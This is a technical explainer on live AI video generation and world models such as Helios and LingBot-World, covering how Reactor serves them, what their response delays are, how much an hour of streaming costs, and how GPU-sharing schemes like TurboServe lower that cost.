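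Generating video during training is slow, and tracing every error back through the whole process would take too much memory. Huang and colleagues therefore used a model with few denoising steps and traced errors through only one step of each chunk. They also gave the cache a fixed size, so the oldest frame drops out when a new one arrives. This keeps the computation per frame from growing as the video gets longer, as compression does for Helios. Their model ran at 17 frames per second on one H100, with a delay of less than a second.

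Self Forcing reduced drift within the length of video the model was trained on. *Rolling Forcing* (September 2025) reports that errors accumulate severely beyond that length. Yuan and colleagues also found that models trained on five chunks often deteriorated soon after the fifth. Developers later trained models on videos lasting tens of seconds or even minutes. This helped, but it was so expensive that most of them kept to models of about 1.3 billion parameters.

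The mismatch between training and use doesn't fully explain drift either. *Trajectory Forcing*, published in November 2026, cites cases of colour shift and blur in models that no longer had the mismatch. Researchers have found good ways to slow drift, but they can't yet fully explain why it happens.

### LingBot-World: from video generator to live world

CausVid and Self Forcing made video streams that a user could steer with text. In January 2026, *Advancing Open-source World Models* (Robbyant Team, 2026) used the same methods to build a world that a user could move through with a keyboard.

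The team started with Wan 2.2, which turns an image into a short video. It has two networks of about 14 billion parameters each. One handles the early, noisy steps that determine layout, and the other handles the later steps that add detail.

A middle stage of training turned the generator into a world model. The team gradually lengthened the training videos from five seconds to 60 so the model would learn to keep a scene consistent. Then it added controls. For each frame, the model receives the camera's rotation and a list of the keys the user is pressing. The team trained only the new parts that handle these controls and froze the rest of the network, because footage with recorded key presses is scarce and retraining everything on it might have spoiled the picture quality.

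The last stage made the model fast. The team switched to causal attention with a key-value cache and kept only the network for noisy steps, which was better at motion. It then distilled the model with DMD while the model ran on its own output, and used a discriminator to recover some of the lost detail. The resulting model, LingBot-World-Fast, generates 16 frames per second at 480p on one GPU node (a server that usually holds several GPUs). The team's comparison with rivals lists LingBot-World as both real-time and 720p, but the reported speed is for 480p.

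LingBot-World 2.0 followed on 9 July 2026. In *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the model causal from the start of their own training instead of converting it near the end. But as the history grew longer, the model relied on it more and got worse at predicting anything new. The team prevented this by mixing ordinary two-way attention with causal attention during training.

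Distillation then had two parts. The first, consistency distillation, trained the student to predict the same finished picture from any point on the teacher's path from noise to video, so that it could skip most of the path. The second, DMD, trained the student on long stretches of its own output to sharpen the picture and limit drift. *LingBot-World-v2 14B causal-fast*, a third-party adaptation for home computers, uses four denoising steps per chunk.

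Gao and colleagues report that the finished system delivers 720p video at 60 frames per second. It reaches this with the help of a separate program called a refiner, which takes the world model's decoded frames, enlarges and sharpens them, and adds new frames in between. The team doesn't give the resolution or frame rate before refinement. The added frames make movement look smoother, but they can't show a response to a new command because they only fill gaps in what the world model has already generated.

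The system also needs far more hardware than Helios. It splits the main network across several GPUs, runs the refiner on several GPUs too, and decodes frames on separate processors. Gao and colleagues don't say how many GPUs the 720p system used. The instructions for Robbyant's published code use eight GPUs to run the 14-billion-parameter fast model at 480p. NVIDIA's *lingbot world* benchmark used four for the first LingBot-World.

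Part of the reason is the size of the cache. Wan's 14-billion-parameter network has 40 layers, and in each layer, a token's key and value contain 5,120 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.8 megabytes per token. A compressed frame covers four frames of video and, at 480 × 832 pixels, has 1,560 tokens, so it takes up nearly 1.3 gigabytes of the cache. At 16 frames per second, each second of video adds about 5 gigabytes. A full minute would need about 300 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. LingBot-World 2.0 limits the cache by choosing which parts of the history to keep based on what the user is doing.

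Smaller machines can run such models with compromises. The adaptation for home computers runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, but it renders a planned route offline instead of responding live. Robbyant also released a 1.3-billion-parameter version of LingBot-World 2.0 for single GPUs. *ABot-World*, a rival model, runs live on one RTX 5090, a desktop card. Its developers report 16 frames per second at 720p with a delay of 1.2 seconds.

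Reactor's customers may not get the performance that a model's developer describes. Reactor hosts the real-time version of Robbyant's *lingbot world v2* (2026), but Robbyant warns on the model's page that the hosted version lacks some functions and that the model runs at full capability only in Robbyant's own set-up.

### What each route gives up

Helios works from only a few seconds of past video and one anchor frame. This compressed history is small enough to process again at every step, so the model needs no cache and fits on one GPU. Because Helios generates video in long chunks and is controlled by text, it suits a stream that viewers redirect occasionally better than a world they walk around in. Yuan and colleagues report some flicker where chunks join, and they did not test Helios above 384 × 640 pixels.

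Causal models lose some of the quality that comes from letting later frames influence earlier ones, though how much is disputed. When Yuan and colleagues added causal attention to Helios-Base, training became unstable and each chunk tended to start a new scene. But Gao and colleagues successfully trained a 14-billion-parameter causal model by mixing the two kinds of attention. Large causal models are therefore possible, and the failure in Helios looks like a problem with that particular combination. Training such models on long stretches of their own output is expensive, however, and so are the GPUs needed to run them live.

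Storing more of the past has not given LingBot-World a reliable memory either. Gao and colleagues generated an hour of uninterrupted video covering 20 scenarios and saw no loss of picture quality, but they presented this as a demonstration, without measurements. They also acknowledge that characters and art style can slowly change over very long sessions. When a user returns to a place that has left the cache, the model usually generates it from scratch.

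## What happens between a user's command and the change on screen?

A viewer who types a new prompt into a Helios stream probably waits between 1.7 and 3.4 seconds for the picture to change, plus a fraction of a second for the network. Nearly all of the wait comes from the model, which has to finish its current chunk and generate the next one before the change can appear. Reactor and its investors have published much smaller figures, some as low as 40 milliseconds, but most of these seem to describe other parts of the process.

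### From secret key to GPU

Reactor gives each developer a secret API key, and anyone who has the key can run sessions at the developer's expense. The key can't go into a web page, because every visitor's browser downloads the page's code. Instead, the developer's server keeps the key, uses it to get a token (a signed string that expires), and sends only the token to the browser. According to Reactor, a token lasts up to six hours.

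With a token, the program can open a connection, which Reactor divides into four states. The connection starts as disconnected. While it is connecting, the program and Reactor's servers agree to create a session. While it is waiting, the session exists but has no GPU yet. The connection becomes ready once a GPU running the chosen model joins the session, and video and commands can flow only after that.

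The wait is normally a few seconds, or longer when other users occupy all the machines that run the model. Reactor doesn't charge for this time, and the viewer queues only once, before the video starts. The length of the queue depends on how many chips Reactor has, and public figures differ. Reactor advertises thousands of GPUs on demand, whereas Nexithon Technologies put the number of secured Nvidia chips in the hundreds. Both could be right if the larger number includes chips that Reactor could rent but hasn't reserved.

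A session stays on the GPU it starts on, mainly because that GPU's memory holds the model's record of the scene, called the key-value cache. With the settings Robbyant published for LingBot-World 2.0, the cache holds 18 compressed frames and takes up about 23 gigabytes at 480 × 832 pixels. Copying it to another machine would take nearly two seconds even over a 100-gigabit link, and the picture would freeze in the meantime.

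If a viewer's phone loses its signal, Reactor keeps the session on its GPU for 30 seconds and continues to charge for it. During that time, the program can reconnect and continue the same scene. Error messages include a suggested wait before retrying, three seconds by default, which leaves time for several attempts. After 30 seconds, Reactor ends the session and the scene is lost. If the program disconnects deliberately, the scene is lost immediately unless the program requests that Reactor hold it.

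### Video in one direction, commands in the other

WebRTC is the standard that browsers use for video calls. The two sides first tell each other which video formats and network addresses they can use, then open an encrypted connection and send video as a stream of small packets. An ordinary streaming service sends video in segments several seconds long and keeps a few in reserve, which makes playback smooth but would delay every response by several seconds. WebRTC keeps very little in reserve. If a packet arrives too late, the receiver can skip the damaged frame and continue.

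At 480 × 832 pixels and 16 frames per second, uncompressed video would require about 150 megabits per second, so the server compresses the frames and the browser decompresses them. Both steps add a little delay.

Commands travel the other way. API Evangelist (2026), a directory of programming interfaces, notes in its profile *Reactor* that they use a WebRTC data channel, which carries messages alongside the video. A minimal JavaScript program for Helios, adapted from Reactor's example, looks like this:

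```js
const live = new Reactor({ modelName: "helios" });

live.on("trackReceived", (name, track) => {
  player.srcObject = new MediaStream([track]);
});
live.on("statusChanged", async (state) => {
  if (state !== "ready") return;
  await live.sendCommand("set_prompt", { prompt: "A harbour at dawn" });
  await live.sendCommand("start", {});
});

await live.connect(token);
```

Here `player` is an autoplaying video element on the page, and `token` comes from the developer's server. The program selects a model, displays the video when it arrives, and waits for the ready state before it sends a prompt and starts generation. To change the scene later, it sends `set_prompt` again. Ahres's estimate of ten lines is fair for this part, but a real application also needs server code for tokens and a way to handle errors and lost connections.

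After each chunk, Helios also sends the application the chunk number, the frame count and the prompt in use. The application can use this information to show viewers that their request is being processed, which helps when the picture takes seconds to change.

### How a research script becomes a live model

Laboratories usually release a model with a script that takes a prompt, generates a clip, saves it and stops. Reactor Runtime is the company's Python framework for turning such a script into a loop that runs until the user leaves. The model's owner declares the inputs that users may change, then writes one function to load the model and another to generate frames. Cut down and renamed from Reactor's simplest example, the main part is:

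```python
class Scene(ReactorPipeline):
    state: Controls          # declares one input: prompt

    def load(self, config):
        self.net = open_weights(config["checkpoint"])

    def inference(self):
        while True:
            frames = self.net.generate(self.state.prompt)
            yield Picture(main_video=frames)
```

`Controls` and `Picture` are short declarations of the input and the output. The Runtime uses `Controls` to create the `set_prompt` command and check the values that users send. The `yield` line hands finished frames to the Runtime, which compresses and sends them, so the owner writes no networking code.

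The loop also causes the delay, because it reads the prompt only at the beginning of each pass. A prompt that arrives while `generate` is running has no effect until the next pass. This hardly matters if each pass produces one frame, but a pass of Helios produces 33.

The model is loaded once. Reactor explains in an earlier guide to the Runtime that the model's parameters stay in memory when a user leaves, while a clean-up step removes that user's scene before the next person arrives. Reloading would be slow because 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each. In this design, each running copy of a model serves one user at a time.

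Reactor says deploying a wrapped model on its cloud takes under three minutes. That can't include retraining an ordinary video generator to run live, which is harder and has to come first.

### Which models Reactor hosts

On launch day, 28 May 2026, Reactor listed only Helios and LingBot, its name for the first LingBot-World. API Evangelist's profile listed seven models by late July. TanStack's *Live Generation*, a guide from an open-source project for web developers, lists four Reactor models for live video. Adding the worlds on TanStack's page about Reactor gave ten names in September and the same ten in November. Those names cover eight models, because Happy Oyster and Orbis each appear in two versions.

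The table gives the earliest dated listing for each model. Reactor may have added some of them earlier.

| Model | What it offers | Earliest dated listing |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCore | A world to walk through | February 2026 |
| Helios | A stream that users redirect with text or images | 10 March |
| LingBot | A world to walk through | 28 May |
| LingBot World 2 | A world to walk through | July |
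| Happy Oyster | A world to move through | July |
| LongLive-2.0 | A film that users direct shot by shot | July |
| SANA-Streaming | Live editing of existing video | July |
| X2 | No description given | July |
| LTX-2 | Talking avatars | 28 August |
| Visko Orbis | A world with generated sound | 8 September |
| FastH3 | Short live clips | 8 September |

In February, Reactor already had a documentation page for WorldCore, which generated video in response to a keyboard and mouse. Helios was therefore not strictly Reactor's first interactive model, although Reactor describes it that way in the changelog. WorldCore was no longer in the catalogue by the launch.

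SANA-Streaming and X2 are missing from TanStack's lists, which doesn't mean that Reactor has withdrawn them. TanStack may simply not support them.

The advertised resolutions may also be higher than those the models generate. Orbis can deliver video at up to 4K, and the summary for LingBot lists 1664 × 960 pixels. But Reactor gives LingBot's default as 480 × 832, exactly half as large in each direction, so the larger picture is probably an enlargement. Helios also has an optional step that enlarges the picture two or four times.

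### How long Helios takes to respond

People use the word "latency" for at least three different times. The frame interval is the time between successive frames, about 51 milliseconds for Helios at 19.5 frames per second. The network round trip is the time it takes a message to reach the server and a reply to return. The response delay is the time from the user's command to the first visible change it causes. A short frame interval does not guarantee a short delay, since a live television broadcast can have a frame interval of 20 milliseconds and still show a goal several seconds after it was scored.

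Helios accepts commands at any time but applies them only at the start of the next chunk. Let C be the number of frames in a chunk and f the number of frames the model generates per second, so that one chunk takes C/f seconds. A command that arrives just before a chunk begins affects that chunk, whose frames are ready C/f seconds later. If the command arrives just after the chunk has begun, it has to wait for that chunk to finish and for the model to generate another. With D for the response delay and N for network time:

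C/f ≤ D − N ≤ 2C/f

This assumes that the model runs continuously and that each chunk starts playing as soon as it is ready. N is about one round trip (the command travels one way and the video the other) plus the time to compress and decompress the video.

With 33 frames per chunk and the 19.5 frames per second that Yuan and colleagues measured, the delay is 1.7 to 3.4 seconds, excluding network time. The average is about 2.5 seconds if commands arrive at random moments. A 50-millisecond round trip adds 2% to that average, so moving the GPU closer to the viewer would barely shorten the delay. In an earlier version of the Helios page, Reactor mentioned "a natural delay of one chunk", which corresponds to the best case of 1.7 seconds.

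The real figures may be better, because Reactor doesn't publish a speed for Helios and the figure of 19.5 frames per second comes from a single H100. Lightspeed credits Reactor's engineers with rewriting the GPU code of open models. When an audience member asked how to get from 16 frames per second to 30, Ahres suggested using several GPUs, optimising the model's parameters and storing them at lower precision. But enlarging the picture takes extra time, and Yuan and colleagues warn that Helios's speed also depends on the processor, memory and driver software, not only the GPU.

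To respond within one second, not counting network delay, Helios would have to generate 33 frames per second if the command arrived at the best moment and 66 if it arrived at the worst. Krea's model ran about 1.6 times as fast on a B200 as on an H100. A similar gain would bring Helios to 32 frames per second, just short of 33. Reaching 66 would require about 3.4 times its measured speed.

Faster hardware alone can't solve the problem, because frames also take time to play. Suppose a model generates chunks of C frames at f frames per second, and the video plays at p frames per second. If the model starts each chunk as late as it safely can, the delay ranges from C/f to C/f + C/p, excluding network time. A Helios chunk lasts 1.4 seconds at 24 frames per second, so even with an infinitely fast GPU, a viewer could still wait 1.4 seconds for the current chunk to finish playing. Keeping every response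 under a second at that frame rate would require shorter chunks or software that discards frames it has already generated.

LongLive-2.0 has the same problem. Reactor gives its chunk length as 29 frames, or about 1.2 seconds at 24 frames per second, and changes take effect only between chunks. If the model generates at playing speed, the delay is 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. Even with a faster model, a command that arrives just after a chunk is started takes at least 1.2 seconds. Keeping a finished chunk in reserve to protect against interruptions would add another 1.2 seconds.

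Planned changes avoid the delay because both models let a program schedule a prompt for a numbered chunk. A story can then change from dawn to a storm exactly when its author wants. An interactive livestream can also hide a few seconds of delay in the time it takes to count votes.

### The delay in a world the user walks through

A two-second delay is much more noticeable when someone is steering. Reactor describes LingBot as responding "frame-to-frame", but says on the same page that movement commands wait for the next chunk. If a user taps a key and releases it before that chunk begins, the character may never move, because the setting has already returned to idle.

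Stopping is delayed too. LingBot's camera turns 5° per compressed frame by default. Since a compressed frame covers about four frames of video, that is 20° per second at 16 frames per second. With a response delay of one second, the camera would turn another 20° after the user let go of the key.

Reactor lists LingBot's latency as under one second at 16 frames per second. *Advancing Open-source World Models* gives the same figures for the original model, so Reactor may have taken them from there instead of measuring its own service. Neither source defines the latency or gives the chunk length with it. By the formula above, every response would come within a second only if chunks had fewer than eight frames. With chunks of 8 to 15 frames, only well-timed commands would get a response that quickly.

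*SCAPE* (2026), a paper on interactive stories set in generated worlds, reports a test of LingBot-World 2.0's 14-billion-parameter model at 480p on one H100. The model took 1.9 seconds to generate a 16-frame chunk, or about 8.4 frames per second. The response delay in that set-up is 1.9 to 3.8 seconds plus network time, slightly longer than for Helios even though the chunks are half as long. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a test of how stable generated worlds remain, used the same chunk length.

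Reactor's version could be much faster, since Robbyant's own instructions for the model use eight GPUs. At 32 frames per second, every response would come within a second, not counting network time. But the advertised 60 frames per second doesn't establish that the model is this fast, because the refiner adds some of those frames afterwards. Gao and colleagues also treat response time and frame rate as the same thing when they describe the system's response time as "sufficient to drive" video at 60 frames per second.

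The viewer sees 60 frames per second. If the refiner doubles the frame rate, the model generates 30 frames per second, and with 16-frame chunks the delay is 0.5 to 1.1 seconds. If the refiner quadruples the rate, the model generates 15 frames per second and the delay is 1.1 to 2.1 seconds. The refiner's own processing time adds to both delays.

Operators have some control over the delay. The documentation for SGLang, open-source software for running models, describes the number of frames per chunk in LingBot-World 2.0 as a setting that affects it. But a model trained on chunks of one length may produce worse video at another. *SCAPE* doesn't compare different chunk lengths.

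*ABot-World-0* (2026), the paper on the model that runs on a desktop graphics card, defines its 1.2-second delay more clearly than most. This is the time from the key press until the computer has decoded the resulting chunk and its first frame is available. A cloud service would add network time. The delay should vary with when the user presses the key, but the paper doesn't specify whether this figure is the average or the best case.

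Chunk length also matters for robots. Shao reports that developers can use Reactor to test robot software in generated environments. Such a test can pause while the model generates a chunk, so a slow response only makes the test take longer. But if a chunk has 16 frames and the scene runs at 16 frames per second, the software receives the results of its actions only once per simulated second. LingBot-World accepts separate controls for each frame, so the software could plan a second of movement in advance, but it couldn't react to anything that happened during that second. According to Nexithon Technologies, the control cycles of real robots last from a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds.

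### What the published latency figures measure

The published figures range from 40 milliseconds to a second. The third column is an interpretation, because most of the speakers didn't define what they were measuring.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 ms "frame latency" | Lightspeed, May 2026 | Time to generate one frame |
| Under 50 ms for streaming | Lightspeed, May 2026 | Network delivery, as a requirement |
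| Under 100 ms | Lightspeed, May 2026 | Response of future models |
| Under 100 ms worldwide | Ahres, 2026 | Network delay, as a requirement |
| Under 1 second "round-trip latency" | Reactor's documentation | Possibly response delay |
| Under 40 ms "end-to-end latency" | Reactor's October release, according to Nexithon Technologies | Possibly delivery without generation |

Lightspeed's frame latency figure of 50 milliseconds is less impressive than it looks. If this means one frame every 50 milliseconds, that is 20 frames per second, and Helios already took only 51 milliseconds per frame when Yuan and colleagues tested it on one H100. If Lightspeed meant something else, such as the time to deliver a finished frame, the figure excludes the time taken to generate the frame.

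Ahres wanted a user in India or Japan to reach a GPU in the same country or as near as possible. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal from Mumbai to Tokyo and back takes at least 67 milliseconds, and longer in practice because real cables don't follow the shortest route. A worldwide limit of 100 milliseconds would therefore require GPUs in many regions. Nexithon Technologies lists the United States, Europe, Japan and Korea, but not India, as places where Reactor has or plans deployments.

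The overview page of Reactor's documentation lists a "round-trip latency" of under one second, beside an example that uses Helios. If this means the network round trip, it is easy to achieve and not much of a selling point. If it means the response delay, Helios would need to run well above its published speed to achieve it for even some commands. LongLive-2.0 can't achieve it for every command, given the chunk length and frame rate in Reactor's documentation.

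The 40-millisecond figure is the hardest to interpret. According to Nexithon Technologies, Reactor's release paired it with a rate of at least 60 frames per second. Nexithon takes it to mean the time between an action and the model's response, about two and a half frames. Shao's article about the same announcement gives no latency figure.

That reading can't apply to Helios, which would have to generate 825 frames per second to finish a chunk in 40 milliseconds. LingBot-World 2.0 would need 400 frames per second with 16-frame chunks. Even a chunk of one compressed frame, which becomes four frames of video, takes 67 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. A model that generates single frames could just about respond within 40 milliseconds. At 60 frames per second, the wait and the generation together take 17 to 33 milliseconds, which leaves at least 7 milliseconds for the network and for compressing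 the video, so the user would have to be close to the data centre.

So the claim describes either an unusually responsive model under good conditions or, more likely, the delay that Reactor's system adds to the model's own. Keeping that added delay small is still useful, since a serving company can't control how long a chunk is. But Helios will take longer than 40 milliseconds to react to a command.

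Nexithon Technologies also repeats a claim by Sapphire Ventures, a Reactor investor, that the industry average is more than 400 milliseconds, but notes that no independent benchmark supports the figure. Without knowing which systems Sapphire included and what it timed, nobody can tell whether the 40- and 400-millisecond figures are for the same delay.

### How an outsider could check

All the figures for Reactor's service come from the company, its staff or its investors. *SCAPE* provides an outside measurement of LingBot-World 2.0, but on the researchers' own set-up. Reactor has promised results on named Nvidia hardware by the end of December 2026. These would help if they include response delays as well as frame rates.

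Developers can take measurements themselves. Reactor's JavaScript kit reports the network round-trip time and the number of frames received per second, updated every two seconds. The Python kit passes each frame to the developer's program, so the program can also time the delay between a command and the change on screen. For example, a tester could leave LingBot's camera still, send a command to turn, and record how long the picture takes to start moving.

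Repeating this test a hundred times at random moments would give the average delay and its spread. The difference between the fastest and slowest responses should be about as long as one chunk takes to play, so the test would also reveal LingBot's chunk length, which Reactor doesn't publish. Running it from several cities would show how much of the delay comes from distance.

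## What does an hour of generated video cost, and why?

An hour of live video from Helios costs $6.12, according to an example in Reactor's documentation from May 2026. That is about twice the current hourly price of renting an H100, but far less than other companies charge for an hour of finished clips. Reactor gives every session its own GPU, so whether the price is cheap for a particular product depends mostly on how many people watch the same stream.

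### What Reactor charges for

Reactor bills for every second that a session holds a GPU, from when the session is ready until it ends. The company summarises the rule as "You pay for the GPU, not the generation." A developer therefore pays as much while a viewer has Helios paused as while the viewer is changing the scene. TanStack still described the billing this way in September.

Customers buy credits in advance, at 10,000 to the dollar, and lose any that they haven't spent after a year. The example lists Helios at 17 credits a second:

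17 ÷ 10,000 = $0.0017 a second

$0.0017 × 3,600 = $6.12 an hour

This may not be the real price. It comes from a sample reply that shows programmers what Reactor's pricing service returns, and at least one other value in the sample doesn't match the company's terms. The sample sets no limit on a customer's balance, but the same page gives a limit of $10,000. Developers can check the current rate through the pricing service, without an account, before planning a product around it.

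Reactor's default limits, listed in *Rate limits*, keep mistakes cheap. A session ends after 20 minutes, so a forgotten browser tab costs at most $2.04. An account can run only five sessions at once, which limits spending to $30.60 an hour. Reactor raises these limits on request. It also advises developers to set a shorter limit for demonstrations, such as five minutes, so that an absent viewer would cost at most 51 cents.

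### How the price compares with renting a GPU

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put H100 rental at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October, but a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised prices. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals, so a small customer would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

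Together AI, a cloud company, charges $5.49 an hour for an H100 that runs inference for a single customer. That service is the closest match to what Reactor sells, and Reactor's example price is 11% higher.

The gap between $2.95 and $6.12 isn't all profit, because Reactor bills only while a session is running but pays for its reserved GPUs all day. If Reactor pays c dollars an hour for a GPU and sells a fraction u of its hours, each hour sold costs c/u. To cover the hardware alone, Reactor has to sell 48% of the hours if c is $2.95, or 58% if c is $3.53. Staff, networking and any payment to the laboratory are extra. Reactor also can't sell every hour, because a viewer who arrives when all the GPUs are busy has to wait.

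A developer can use the same ratio to decide whether to rent a GPU directly. Renting an H100 and running the published version of Helios on it would be cheaper for a developer who can keep the GPU busy for more than 48% of the day, or about 11.6 hours. This comparison leaves out engineers' time, which could easily cost a small team more than the GPU.

These calculations assume that Reactor runs each Helios session on one H100, which the company hasn't confirmed. A B200 rents for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes. If Reactor paid that rate and ran one session at a time on each B200, it would lose money charging $6.12 even if it sold every hour.

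Other models in Reactor's catalogue probably cost much more to run. Robbyant's instructions for LingBot-World 2.0 use eight GPUs, which would cost $23.60 an hour if they were H100s. FastH3, which generates short clips with sound, needs even more computing power. vLLM, an open-source project for running models, tested it on eight B300s, which are newer than the B200 and rent for $10.85 an hour each. They produced 10.1 seconds of video in about 8.7 seconds, so an hour of video would cost about $75 in GPU time. Each frame was 1344 × 768 pixels, with about four times as many pixels as the 384 × 640 frames that Yuan and colleagues used to test Helios.

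vLLM made complete files, and Reactor may run FastH3 differently. Even so, no single hourly rate could sensibly cover both models.

### How the price compares with finished clips

Services that make finished clips usually charge for each second of footage. Comfy, which sells access to other companies' models, introduced the video model FLUX 3 Max at 12.82 credits a second for 720p. Comfy sells 211 credits for a dollar, so this is about 6.1 cents a second, or $219 for an hour of footage. VLM Run charges 15 or 40 cents a second, depending on the quality setting, or $540 or $1,440 an hour. Its price list doesn't give the resolution.

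Helios costs 0.17 cents a second, about 1/36 as much as FLUX 3 Max. If Reactor runs Helios at 384 × 640, picture size explains part of the difference, because a 720p frame has 3.75 times as many pixels. Helios would still be nine or ten times cheaper per pixel. The rest of the difference may come from Helios using fewer denoising steps, from its lower quality, or from what each seller thinks customers will pay.

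Decart's *API Pricing* listed live video at 720p for two credits a second in October 2025, and clip generation at the same resolution for eight. But the live products restyle or edit footage that the customer supplies, which is a different task from inventing a scene.

Someone who wants finished footage may also discard most of a live session. A director who keeps one minute from an hour of Helios pays about 10 cents per second kept, which is more than FLUX 3 Max costs. Helios is cheaper only if the director keeps at least 2.8% of the footage, or about 100 seconds per hour. Directors discard ordinary clips too, so the true threshold is lower.

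### A thousand players or one audience

Suppose a thousand people each explore their own Helios stream. At the example rate, the developer would pay $6,120 an hour, and the largest balance Reactor allows would last 98 minutes. The other default limits allow no more than a thousand streams at once, since an account can open 50 sessions a minute for each model and each session lasts 20 minutes. Reactor would need a thousand GPUs, and Nexithon Technologies said it had secured only hundreds of chips. A customer this large would have to negotiate, and would probably get a lower price.

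This cost is difficult for a game developer to cover. A player's own console or computer normally draws the picture, so another hour of play costs the developer almost nothing. With Helios, that hour costs $6.12. Someone who plays for 20 hours a month would cost the developer $122, and a $15 subscription would cover less than two and a half hours. With a flat subscription, the developer would lose the most money on the people who play the most. It could instead sell playing time by the minute, limit generated video to short scenes or have several players share a stream.

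The cost is easier to manage in advertising because the sessions are short. Thirty seconds of Helios costs 5.1 cents, or $51 for a thousand viewers, on top of what the advertiser pays for the space. The advertiser can reduce this by showing an ordinary video first and opening a session only when someone clicks. If 2% of viewers click and then play for a minute, generation costs $2.04 per thousand viewers.

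A live show that the audience steers by voting needs only one session. Everyone sees the same picture, so generating it costs $6.12 an hour whether ten people watch or a million. Distribution costs extra, and the price depends on the method. Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists $0.002 a minute for each participant in a WebRTC video call. Sending the stream to a thousand viewers this way would cost $120 an hour, about 20 times as much as generating it.

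Cloudflare charges $0.010 a minute, or 60 cents an hour, to export a stream in the formats that ordinary streaming services use. The connection that feeds the export costs another 12 cents an hour. The producer could send the exported stream to a platform such as YouTube, which distributes video at its own expense.

| Use of Helios for an hour, with 1,000 viewers | Generation | Distribution | Total per viewer |
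|---|---|---|---|
| A separate session for each viewer | $6,120 | Included | $6.12 |
| One stream, sent to each viewer over WebRTC | $6.12 | $120 | 12.6 cents |
| One stream, exported to a video platform | $6.12 | $0.72 | 0.7 cents |

The vote hides the delay that a platform adds, but the 20-minute session limit is a nuisance. Unless Reactor raises it, the producer has to start a new session from the last frame of the old one, and nothing else from the earlier scene carries over.

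Private streams can still make sense when each user's time is valuable. For a filmmaker trying out the look of a scene, $6.12 an hour is a minor expense. The price is a problem mainly for entertainment that people expect to enjoy for many hours at little or no cost.

### How several viewers can share a GPU

Private streams would be cheaper if several of them could run on the same GPU. *TurboServe* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system for doing this. It uses batching, suspends idle sessions, moves sessions between GPUs and automatically adjusts the number of GPUs. Several of the researchers work at Shengshu Technology, a Chinese video-generation company, and the team tested the system on records of the company's traffic.

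Batching means generating chunks for several sessions together. Each GPU holds one copy of the model. The software runs the model once for all the sessions that are ready for their next chunk, then returns each chunk to its session.

A simple formula shows why this saves money and why it adds delay. Suppose it takes a + bn seconds to generate one chunk for each of n sessions, where a is the work that the GPU does once for the group and b is the extra work for each session. The GPU time per session is then

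(a + bn)/n = b + a/n

which falls as more sessions join. But every viewer waits a + bn seconds for a chunk, and that rises. If it exceeds the time the chunk takes to play, the video stalls. TurboServe therefore limits the number of sessions on each GPU.

Many users stop interacting for a while and then return. When a user goes idle, TurboServe copies the session's stored state from the GPU to the server's ordinary memory and gives its place on the GPU to another user. It copies the state back when the first user becomes active again.

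Sessions also last for very different lengths of time, from a single short clip to tens of minutes. A set of GPUs that starts out evenly loaded can end up with some crowded and others nearly empty. The most crowded GPU determines the worst delay, so TurboServe considers moving a session off it and scores each possible move:

gain = L − L′ − ηκ

L is the worst delay now, L′ is the worst delay after the move, κ is the penalty for moving the session, and η is the weight given to that penalty. The software repeatedly makes the move with the largest gain until no move has a positive gain. It moves sessions only between chunks and transfers only their stored state, since the other GPU already has the model. In the tests, a move took 23 to 30 milliseconds, or 2–3% of the time it takes to generate a chunk.

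TurboServe also changes the number of GPUs as demand changes. Its target is

M = ⌈N/(Kρ)⌉

where N is the number of sessions that need a GPU, K is the most that one GPU can serve, ρ is the share of that capacity the operator wants to use, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 40 sessions, a limit of five per GPU and a target of 70%, the system needs 12 GPUs. It acts only when the load on the busiest GPU moves more than a set margin, such as ten percentage points, away from the target. Otherwise it would keep adding and releasing GPUs over small changes. Before releasing a GPU, it moves the sessions elsewhere. After adding one, it spreads the existing sessions out to use it.

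Unpredictable demand requires more spare capacity. Jiang and colleagues found that the cheapest safe target was 80% when demand was steady but only 25% when users arrived in large bursts. GPU costs were more than twice as high with bursts as with steady demand. They attribute the increase to the bursts, but the peak number of active sessions also rose from 23 to 59, so much of the extra cost may have come from serving more people.

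### How much TurboServe saves

Jiang and colleagues first tested the ideas on eight H100s, using ten minutes of Shengshu's traffic with an average of about 23 active sessions. The baseline already used batching and suspended idle sessions. It assigned each new session to the least busy GPU, never moved it, and kept all eight GPUs running. The team then added migration, autoscaling (automatically changing the number of GPUs), or both.

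| Method | Worst delay for a chunk | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.71 seconds | $3.99 |
| Migration | 0.52 seconds (27% lower) | $3.99 |
| Autoscaling | No more than 0.71 seconds | $2.69 (33% lower) |
| Migration and autoscaling | 0.65 seconds (8% lower) | $2.38 (40% lower) |

Combining migration and autoscaling gave the lowest cost, but the delay was longer than with migration alone because fewer GPUs were doing the work. Migration also made autoscaling more effective by spreading sessions evenly, so that one crowded GPU no longer made the whole system look short of capacity.

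Sharing GPUs, which the baseline already did, saved more than the improved scheduling. Eight GPUs running for ten minutes is 1.33 GPU-hours, so the baseline's $3.99 cost implies a price of about $2.99 per GPU-hour. A private GPU for every active session would therefore have cost $2.99 per hour of service, even if the operator stopped paying for it the moment the user became idle. The baseline provided about 3.8 hours of service in total, at $1.05 an hour. Adding both methods cut that to 63 cents.

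The main experiments used 16 H20s, which are Nvidia GPUs made for the Chinese market, and up to 64 B300s. The models resembled LongLive and had between 1.3 billion and about 7 billion parameters. TurboServe reduced the worst delay by 37.5% on average at the same cost as the simpler systems, or reduced the cost by 37.2% under the same limit on delay. An operator can't expect both reductions in full.

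The averages also depend on which simpler systems the team chose for comparison. In one test, TurboServe cost 38.3% less than a system that assigned sessions to GPUs in turn, but only 16.7% less than one that chose the GPU with the most free memory. An operator who already assigns sessions sensibly might save much less than the average.

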